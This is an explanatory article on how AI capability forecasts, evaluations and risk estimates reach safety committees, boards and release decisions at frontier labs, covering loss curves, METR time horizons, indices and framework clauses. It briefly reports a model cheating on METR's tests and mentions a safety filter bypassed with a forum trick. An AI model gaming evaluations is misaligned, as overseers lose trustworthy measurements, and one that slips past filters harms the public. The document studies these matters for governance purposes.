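# How AI capability forecasts reach boards, safety committees and release decisions

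## Who makes AI forecasts, who decides, and what passes between them

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date or after some amount of training, ideally with a probability. The companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these forecasts because they have to commit money, computers and staff to a model long before anyone can test it. Some forecasts are about what customers will pay for, and others are about dangers, such as whether a future model could help someone make a biological weapon or could break into well-defended computer systems on its own.

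By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will test, monitor and control its most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary. The frameworks commonly include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards. A typical example is Critical, OpenAI's top threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a stated goal.

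### Evaluation, forecast and risk estimate

Leaders may hear about a dangerous ability through a test result, a prediction or a judgement about harm, and these are easy to confuse. A capability evaluation tests what an existing model can do. A capability forecast predicts what a later model, or the same model after more training, will be able to do. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, given a capability and the safeguards in place. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to doing all three as separate tasks. They test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far.

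An invented case shows why the separation matters. A company sells a model called Heron 2 and is about to train Heron 3. In January the chief executive receives three statements. The testers report that Heron 2, working alone, broke into 12 of 40 practice computer systems. The forecasters give an 80% probability that Heron 3, which will finish training in October, will break into between 26 and 34 of the same 40. The risk analysts estimate that if a model in that range is released with the planned safeguards, there is about a 1 in 50 chance of a billion-dollar attack in the first year.

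Suppose the testers are right and everyone else is wrong. Heron 2 does manage 12, but the new training method disappoints and Heron 3 manages only 15. The analysts expected the planned filter on harmful requests to stop most attackers, but anyone can get past it with a trick copied from a forum, so their figure for a model of the expected ability was far too low. The score of 12 was sound, but it contained no information about next year's training or about the filter.

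In another case, only the forecasters are right. The testers gave Heron 2 clumsy tools, and with better ones it would have scored 20. The forecasters had relied mainly on the computing power used in each training run, not on that test score, and Heron 3 scores 30, as they forecast. The analysts are still wrong because they never considered that someone might steal the model and run it without a filter.

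The analysts can also be the only ones who are right. Suppose the testers undercounted again and Heron 3 manages 38, well above the forecast. The analysts had argued that a billion-dollar attack requires a patient, organised criminal group, that such groups are rare, and that better software hardly changes the odds. If they are right about that, their estimate of 1 in 50 still holds, even though both numbers they started from were wrong.

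Evaluations tend to underestimate what a model can do, because staff often get more out of it later with better prompts or better software around it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score on a stand-in test doesn't establish that it has. When OpenAI could not show that a model was below a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it.

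Forecasts have a different weakness: one result is little evidence of how reliable the forecaster is. An honest 80% range should miss one time in five. A leader would like to know the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, but nobody can work that out from forecasts about a single AI model.

People confuse evaluations with forecasts partly because evaluations are evidence for forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages showing that Microsoft tests its most advanced models on general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, long-context reasoning and advanced software engineering, and treats these as precursors of dangerous abilities. Rising scores on such tests are a reason to expect trouble later, but someone still has to state what trouble to expect, how likely it is and by when.

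The step from ability to harm is even easier to skip. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, company frameworks in many cases do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. A director who hears that a model has crossed a threshold therefore learns something about what the model can do, but not much about the harm it could cause. Yet the director has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards.

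### Who decides what

Technical staff run the tests, fit the trends, write the estimates and decide what goes into the summary that everyone above them reads. At many companies, the next level up is a safety committee, a group of staff that reviews the evidence on a model's risks and advises the executives. The committee usually only makes recommendations, which leadership can approve or reject under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance. The chief executive normally makes the final decision, alone or with a few other executives.

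The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can replace them. Some boards assign a committee of directors to oversee the executives' safety decisions. Directors are mostly part-time and depend heavily on what executives choose to show them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tries to reduce that dependence. It recommends that the executive who monitors risk not also run research or product development, and that an auditor or similar person report to the board on whether the company's risk process is adequate.

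The outside parties are regulators and independent assessors. Regulators' powers vary considerably. The EU's AI Office receives each signatory's safety framework and a report on each covered model. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, has a softer role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers expertise and says it does not wish to mandate requirements. Independent assessors such as the nonprofit METR test models and publish findings, sometimes from inside the company, as in the pilot OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors have no vote on a release, and their influence comes from what they find and whom they can tell.

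A release decision is a decision to deploy, restrict, delay or withhold a model, including for use inside the company. It comes late in a series of choices, and the available evidence changes along the way.

| Decision | What leaders can know by then |
| --- | --- |
| Start a training run | Forecasts, and tests of earlier models; the new model doesn't exist |
| Continue or pause the run | Tests of unfinished versions, and forecasts of the finished one |
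| Let the company's own staff use the model | Tests of a finished or nearly finished model |
| Release it to a limited group | Tests of the model together with its safeguards |
| Release it generally | The same, and experience with the first users |
| Delay, withhold or withdraw it | Any of the above, and reports of incidents |

Companies used to argue mostly about the lower rows, but the upper rows now matter more because a model that can attack computer systems is a hazard to its developer and to outsiders before any customer uses it. OpenAI requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026 the company went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement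 learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

Limited release is the usual compromise: a company gives access to vetted users first and expands it as it gains experience. Whether this reduces risk depends on who the vetted users are and whether anyone is prepared to stop the expansion.

### Lead time

Heron 3 finishes training in October, and the company plans to launch it in mid-November. The testers finish a week before launch and find that the model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive can still call off the launch. But suppose the threshold requires a safeguard that takes nine months to build, perhaps a rebuilt security system to protect the model from theft. If work starts when the test result comes in, the safeguard will be ready in August. To have it ready for launch, engineers must start in mid-February, about eight months before there is a finished Heron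 3 to test.

Those nine months are the safeguard's lead time, the time needed to build it. A useful warning must come at least that far ahead, and in February the only warning available is a forecast.

The forecast does not have to be confident. Let *p* be the probability that Heron 3 crosses the threshold. Building the safeguard costs $20 million, and a nine-month delay costs a further $180 million in lost sales. A company that starts in February pays $20 million whatever happens. A company that waits pays nothing if the model stays below the threshold and $200 million if it doesn't, so its expected cost is 200*p* million. Starting early is cheaper whenever 200*p* is more than 20, that is, whenever *p* is above 10%. A forecaster who gives Heron 3 a 15% chance of crossing thinks it probably won't, and has still given the chief executive a good reason to start work. A chief executive who hears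 only "probably not" will wait. (The sum leaves out the harm done if the company loses patience and launches without the safeguard, which would push the bar lower.)

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 only partly fits this picture. On 7 August the company announced that, based on tests of the unfinished model, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later the company began a phased release, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased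 rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Less than a month passed between "cannot rule out" and the first customers. That is weak evidence that late tests are good enough, because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as having reached High, the level below Critical. The August tests led the company to finish and harden safeguards it already had. OpenAI had also prepared ahead in biology, setting out stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold there.

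People outside the company also need advance notice. Evaluators need staff free when training ends, and a government may want to prepare its cyber defences before a model arrives. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) therefore proposes that companies disclose a model's expected capability level before training begins, to the public or at least to trusted bodies such as their home governments. He adds that outsiders could check the figure against the planned computing power, the size of the dataset and the length of the run, since these should roughly agree. He concedes that nobody can predict capabilities perfectly and that companies must keep watching for surprises during training. A company that uses an early forecast to prepare still needs the late test to check that its preparations suit the model.

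### Accuracy and uptake

An accurate forecast doesn't help if the chief executive ignores it. Uptake is how much a forecast changes what decision-makers do, whether or not it is accurate. In February the forecasters may be exactly right about Heron 3, and the security budget may still go to something else. In another year a confident executive with a bad forecast may get a whole safeguard team moved onto a danger that never arrives, while a real one goes unattended. An evaluation of forecasters has to cover both accuracy and uptake, because accuracy scores wouldn't show that the February forecast was ignored, and the bad forecast would count as a success if influence were the only measure.

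*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate the results. Fifteen experts took part and twelve completed the ratings. Their highest priorities included how to validate forecasts and how to make them "action-guiding". The panel was small, and its members were rating research topics, not reporting on what leaders do. Still, they listed the two problems separately, and better validation would not by itself ensure that forecasts guide decisions.

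The influence of forecasts on decisions is hard to measure because leaders who delay a launch after reading a forecast may have had other reasons to delay it. Acting on a forecast can also make its accuracy harder to judge. If a company responds to a warning of harm by building a safeguard and no harm follows, the warning looks mistaken afterwards. This is less of a problem for capability forecasts than for risk estimates, because testers can still measure a model's underlying ability after the company adds a filter on harmful requests. They can't do so if the company cancels the training run that would have produced the model.

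A leader may use a forecast because of informal trust, a willingness to rely on the forecaster based on acquaintance, reputation or past dealings. Relying on trust is fast, and it works when the forecaster's reasons are hard to write down. But it doesn't necessarily make the forecast more likely to be right. The leader trusts the person rather than the particular claim, so they may keep relying on someone whose forecasts have stopped being good, and may never hear from a better forecaster elsewhere in the organization.

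The other candidate is a written forecasting method that another person could repeat and whose results can be scored. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a simple example. In a 1995 textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone with the same ratings could have checked their work. But few dangerous capabilities have thirty years of clean ratings, and a chief executive may have no particular reason to care about a stranger's chart. Defence planners have received both kinds of forecast since the 1940s, so their record is a useful comparison.

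Trust and method can work together. A leader may come to trust a forecaster because she has scored her predictions for years and reported the misses as well as the hits. A trusted adviser may be the only person who can get a busy board to look at a scored forecast. The combination can also mislead, as when a board accepts a chart because of the adviser's standing and nobody else has rerun the numbers.

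## How a capability forecast is made and tied to a trigger

Forecasters can draw on several kinds of evidence to predict what a model will be able to do months ahead. Small training runs show how fast a model's errors shrink as the developer adds computing power. Tests of earlier models show how long a task each one could finish, and indices combine many test scores into one number. Forecasters can also use the opinions of employees and outside experts. None of this evidence obliges anyone to act until the company ties it to a trigger, which is a result or forecast, fixed in advance, that requires someone to act or to review a decision.

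### Training loss

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers track progress by the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that they compute it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

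To forecast the loss of a large model, developers train a series of small ones with the same recipe and fit a curve, commonly

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. The constant c is a floor that extra computing can't push the loss below, and b is negative, so the loss falls towards the floor as C grows. Suppose the floor is 0.50, and runs of 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing finish with losses of 1.30, 0.90 and 0.70. The part of the loss above the floor is 0.80, then 0.40, then 0.20, so it halves with every hundredfold increase in computing. A run of a million units should finish near 0.60, and the company can work this out before paying for the run.

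OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in March 2023, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). It also predicted the model's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Both predictions were close, but the coding forecast left out the 15 hardest exercises. OpenAI sorted the rest by difficulty, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The company also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

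Predicting ability from loss is still the weak step. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should adopt the measure for shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. The forecast gives a range of loss but doesn't specify which capabilities will appear there. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The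 HumanEval forecast is a small counterexample, but predicting a score on short exercises is very different from predicting research mathematics.

A forecast date can also depend heavily on which part of a trend the forecaster extends. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

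Nobody knows how long the steep line will last. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is a one-off catch-up, in which OpenAI fixed a two-year failure to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the line should flatten. Pachocki's post suggests instead that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, but it gives no probability, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test text is small. The data come from 13 models, and only a few months of them follow the break. I would not be comfortable setting a safeguard budget on the steep line alone, because it may overstate future progress, but a budget that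 assumes the old line may understate it.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that, among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on a public capability index still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%).

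*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a trigger. Each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But if Ivanov's estimate carries over to the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain, a cap on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress.

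### Task length

METR's time horizon is easier to explain to a board. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

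A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 10 hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate differs from task to task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The forecast comes from plotting models' horizons against their release dates and measuring how long the horizons take to double. METR (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A later fit to models released after 2023 gave 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,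 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

The trend's doubling time is more certain than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether harder tasks had stronger human experts, a bias that might change the doubling time too. Long tasks are the main difficulty. In the suite METR used before November, only 5 of 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and an early version of Anthropic's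 Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55.

Cheating makes a model's time horizon even harder to measure. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

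Time horizons are also hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time may thus hide changes in the underlying pace of progress. Second, the tasks have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reaching a threshold for automated research probably depends on the judgement needed to design a useful evaluation at least as much as on the ability to complete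 long coding tasks.

### Capability indices

An index takes scores from many tests, estimates how hard each test is, and places every model on one scale. It can still distinguish between models after they max out one test, because it includes harder ones. On the research group Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that December, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached nearly 159 in March 2026. Forecasters can extend this trend. But a score has no meaning outside the scale, so a director can't tell from a forecast of 170 by next summer whether the model could hack into a power company.

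The choice of tests also affects the forecast. Epoch AI analysed four capability measures and found that progress had sped up on three of them around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on the fourth, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

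Google DeepMind keeps its own index. In October 2026 the company reported that the index had risen at a steady rate and that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment. That explanation may well be right, but forecasters still have to decide whether a score above the trend is an exception or the start of faster progress, and outsiders can't easily check that decision when the index is internal.

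Whether progress appears to have accelerated can also depend on the measure. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in early 2026, but Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Until someone settles the question, an executive who sees only the loss chart will have a different idea of how much time they have than one who sees only an index.

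### Staff surveys and expert judgement

Surveys are useful when a model has maxed out the available tests. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic said in the model's system card that its conclusion about this ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

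This is a capability forecast with a date and a fairly concrete outcome. The respondents had used the model in their own work and could consider things that no benchmark covers. But they were a small group of 16 colleagues who probably shared many assumptions and knew roughly what a "yes" would lead to. A survey also provides little information about next year unless its question is about that period.

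Expert forecasters often start from a trend and adjust it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026 of the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 by year-end. Cotra thought the pace might have picked up, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week is near her 80th percentile, although the change in METR's tasks makes the comparison rough. Because she gave percentiles, readers can see how far the forecast missed. Her median was too low, but one outcome in five should land above the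 80th percentile.

A purely statistical extrapolation did worse on a related question. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict the length of tasks that models could complete without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that Astra's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

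Company leaders also make predictions that are partly plans. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and added that the company might completely fail to meet them. Goals differ from forecasts because people set them partly to motivate staff and investors. But OpenAI also describes its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement as fully automated AI research. The safety committee can plan backwards from March 2028 if it treats the date as a real prediction, but if it treats the date as an aspiration, it needs a separate forecast with a probability attached.

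### From a trend to a deadline

Counting backwards takes one formula. If H₀ is the task length a model can manage today and d is the doubling time in months, then after t months the length is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a hypothetical company's best model has a horizon of 20 hours, and its framework requires a new security system once a model reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks. Going from 20 to 160 hours takes three doublings (40, 80, 160). The company therefore has 12 months if the horizon doubles every four months, but only 9 if it doubles every three. If the security system takes nine months to build, the company must decide to build it within three months in the first case and today in the second.

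An error in the starting point can matter more than that. Suppose the doubling time is four months but the 20-hour figure is wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible.

| Horizon today | Doubling time | Months until 160 hours | When work must start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hours | 4 months | 12 | In 3 months |
| 20 hours | 3.6 months | 10.8 | In just under 2 months |
| 20 hours | 3 months | 9 | Today |
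| 46 hours | 4 months | 7.2 | Almost 2 months ago |
| 8.7 hours | 4 months | 16.8 | In almost 8 months |

The definition of success can matter even more. According to Metavert, the tasks that recent models complete 80% of the time are about four to ten times shorter than those they complete half the time. If task length doubles every four months, models reach a given length at 80% success 8 to 13 months after they reach it at 50%. If a framework's trigger is "can complete month-long projects" with no success rate, people can therefore disagree by more than half a year about when models meet it.

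### Whether the odds justify the cost

Once a company knows the deadline, it still has to decide whether to spend the money. The general rule, which the Heron 3 calculation followed, is that spending is justified if p × loss avoided exceeds cost, where p is the probability that the company will need the safeguard. Suppose the company with the 20-hour model plans to launch its next one in nine months. The security system costs $30 million, and needing it but not having it would cost $600 million, so the spending is justified if p is above 30/600, or 5%.

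The engineers can get quotes for the $30 million. The finance department can argue about the $600 million, but an error of a factor of two only moves the bar to 2.5% or 10%. Estimates of p can differ far more. To reach 160 hours in nine months, the horizon must double three times, about every 91 days. One analyst uses METR's earlier doubling time of 129 days with its range of 104 to 158, treats the starting horizon of 20 hours as exact, and gets a p well below 1%. Another uses the newer figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days), treats the factor of 2.3 as one standard deviation of error in the starting horizon, and gets a p of about one in three.

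Both analysts used published numbers and did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether to spend $30 million. This is why p is the contested term. An executive who doesn't want to spend the money can choose the first analysis without saying anything false, and a safety team that wants the budget can choose the second. One launch won't show which analyst was right. A company can limit this kind of choice by committing to a method, including how it handles measurement error, before anyone knows the result.

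### Forecasting clauses in company frameworks

Most companies have not fixed a method for tying forecasts to thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Only xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, while the others mostly describe abilities in words. OpenAI, for instance, sets its High threshold for AI self-improvement at an effect equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A trend line can't give a date for reaching a threshold like that until someone decides which time horizon or index score corresponds to it, and that judgement can move the deadline as much as the forecast does.

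Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, and set a sixfold safety buffer to allow for future progress. Version 2, from October 2024, asked staff to make "informal forecasts" of whether further training and better use of the model would improve its results before the next round of testing. Staff used the forecasts to judge whether a model was far enough below a threshold. The clause remained through version 2.2, the one METR compared in December 2025, and specified no probability, method or scoring. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with one built around periodic risk reports, but a model can still improve between reports.

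Google DeepMind builds the forecast into its tests. Its framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, to flag when a model might reach that level before the next tests. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, which Google DeepMind may widen if progress speeds up. Choosing the size of the buffer requires a forecast of how much capabilities will grow between tests. Suppose the tests in the invented case are three months apart. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, so the alert should go off at about 95 hours. If it doubles every three months, the alert should go off at 80 hours.

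Neither alert would leave time to build the security system. To have nine months of warning, the company would need an alert at a horizon of about 34 hours if the horizon doubles every four months, or 20 hours if it doubles every three. A buffer that covers only the time between tests therefore protects a company only if its safeguards are nearly ready when the alert comes. The EU's code of practice comes closer to addressing the longer lead time, since signatories must estimate when they will reach the next risk tier.

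In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures. It also promised that if a model reached Critical risk, or if staff forecast that it would, safeguards would be in place by the time the model got there. The April 2025 version kept part of this by requiring safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical capability.

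The 2025 framework gives less prominence to the general promise to forecast. OpenAI's summary of the framework covers deciding where to focus, measuring capabilities, safeguarding against severe harm, and building trust, but has no heading for forecasting. The wording about models "forecasted to reach" Critical doesn't specify who makes the forecast or how likely the outcome must be, so a 15% chance might be enough, or 60% might be required.

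The 2025 framework builds in lead time in another way. It treats High self-improvement as a milestone by which OpenAI must already have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. That helps because one of the two tests for Critical self-improvement requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time anyone can confirm this, the model has been speeding up research for months. The other test, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is meant to give earlier notice, but someone still has to recognise such an agent.

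### When uncertainty is the trigger

Companies can avoid some of the argument over p by adding safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Under an ordinary trigger, they would wait until tests show that it has. Anthropic applied this "cannot rule out" standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI applied it to Astra in August 2026.

METR reported a range of 8.5 to 55 hours for the early Mythos Preview, with a best estimate of 17.4 hours. Suppose a company's threshold were 40 hours. An ordinary trigger, which waits for the bottom of the range to pass the threshold, would not go off for another nine months at a doubling time of four months. A "cannot rule out" trigger would already have gone off, because the top of the range is above 40. The uncertainty in the test would therefore give the company about nine more months of warning, almost exactly the time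 it needs to build its security system.

The drawback of gaining that time is that some models will trigger safeguards they turn out not to need. Someone also still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a dangerous capability. This can be straightforward when a model is far from having one. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, found it in line with the trend, and judged the model a low-risk step for both automated AI research and escaping human control. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was anywhere from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating, so the test could not have ruled out that it had crossed a 40-hour threshold.

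A company in that position has good reason to pay for better tests, because it needs better evidence to lift the requirement. But it can also accept weaker evidence, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out its automated tests. The company could no longer use those tests to rule out the next threshold, so it relied on the opinions of 16 employees instead.

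## How AI companies carry forecasts to executives and boards

The largest AI companies publish rules on who writes up the evidence about a model, who reviews it and who decides what to do. Most of these rules cover test results for a model nearly ready to launch. A forecast about next year's model has to reach the same people, but the rules rarely require anyone to write it down and send it to them.

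### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the company's main route for getting forecasts to its leaders. Each covered model goes through automated tests before launch. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, add anything that affects how to interpret them, and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a safety committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for slower, more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

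The group also relies on a Safeguards Report when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI wants this report to cover the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. It should also state any notable limits of the information behind it. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

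Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a designee. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk and how much money and staff to give the safeguards.

The Safety Advisory Group itself approves the company's threat models, which are accounts of how an ability could lead to severe harm, and settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. If the group concludes from the Capabilities Report that a model is below every threshold, it can recommend that the company take no further action, and the question of whether the safeguards are good enough may never come up.

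Executives appoint the members and chair of the group that makes these judgements, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year, and executives may reappoint them. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives, but they also mean that a member who often recommends delay must rely on the executives whose plans they would delay to reappoint them.

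Executives may also decide without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want it to be able to "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for this, since a committee that could block a decision by not meeting would have an unintended veto, and the company might need to restrict a model within hours in an emergency. But the clause isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's reasoning, so there is little to document when executives bypass it. The company separately promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks they are necessary.

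### Where a forecast enters

A Capabilities Report covers an existing model. Forecasts have a smaller role in the 2025 framework, mainly in a clause that lets the Safety Advisory Group recommend longer-term investments "forecasted to be necessary for upcoming models". Staff are also supposed to start on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Neither clause requires a written forecast or specifies who should receive one.

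The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), called for a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the executives and the board of directors. A Preparedness team was to run evaluations, forecast changes in catastrophic risk, summarise the evidence for an early warning and combine all this in the report. The advisory group's chair, the executives or the board could change how often the report came.

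OpenAI worked through a hypothetical example in which its Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model. The team updates its estimates of how abilities grow with scale and projects that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. It puts the forecast in its report and asks for a fast-track review. Once the advisory group and the chief executive accept the evidence, the company must stop developing the model further until it has enough safeguards. The board sees the decision and doesn't overrule it.

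In this example, a forecast alone stops a training run six months before anyone could test the finished model. With Astra in 2026, the warning came from tests of the unfinished model. The 2025 version has no worked examples.

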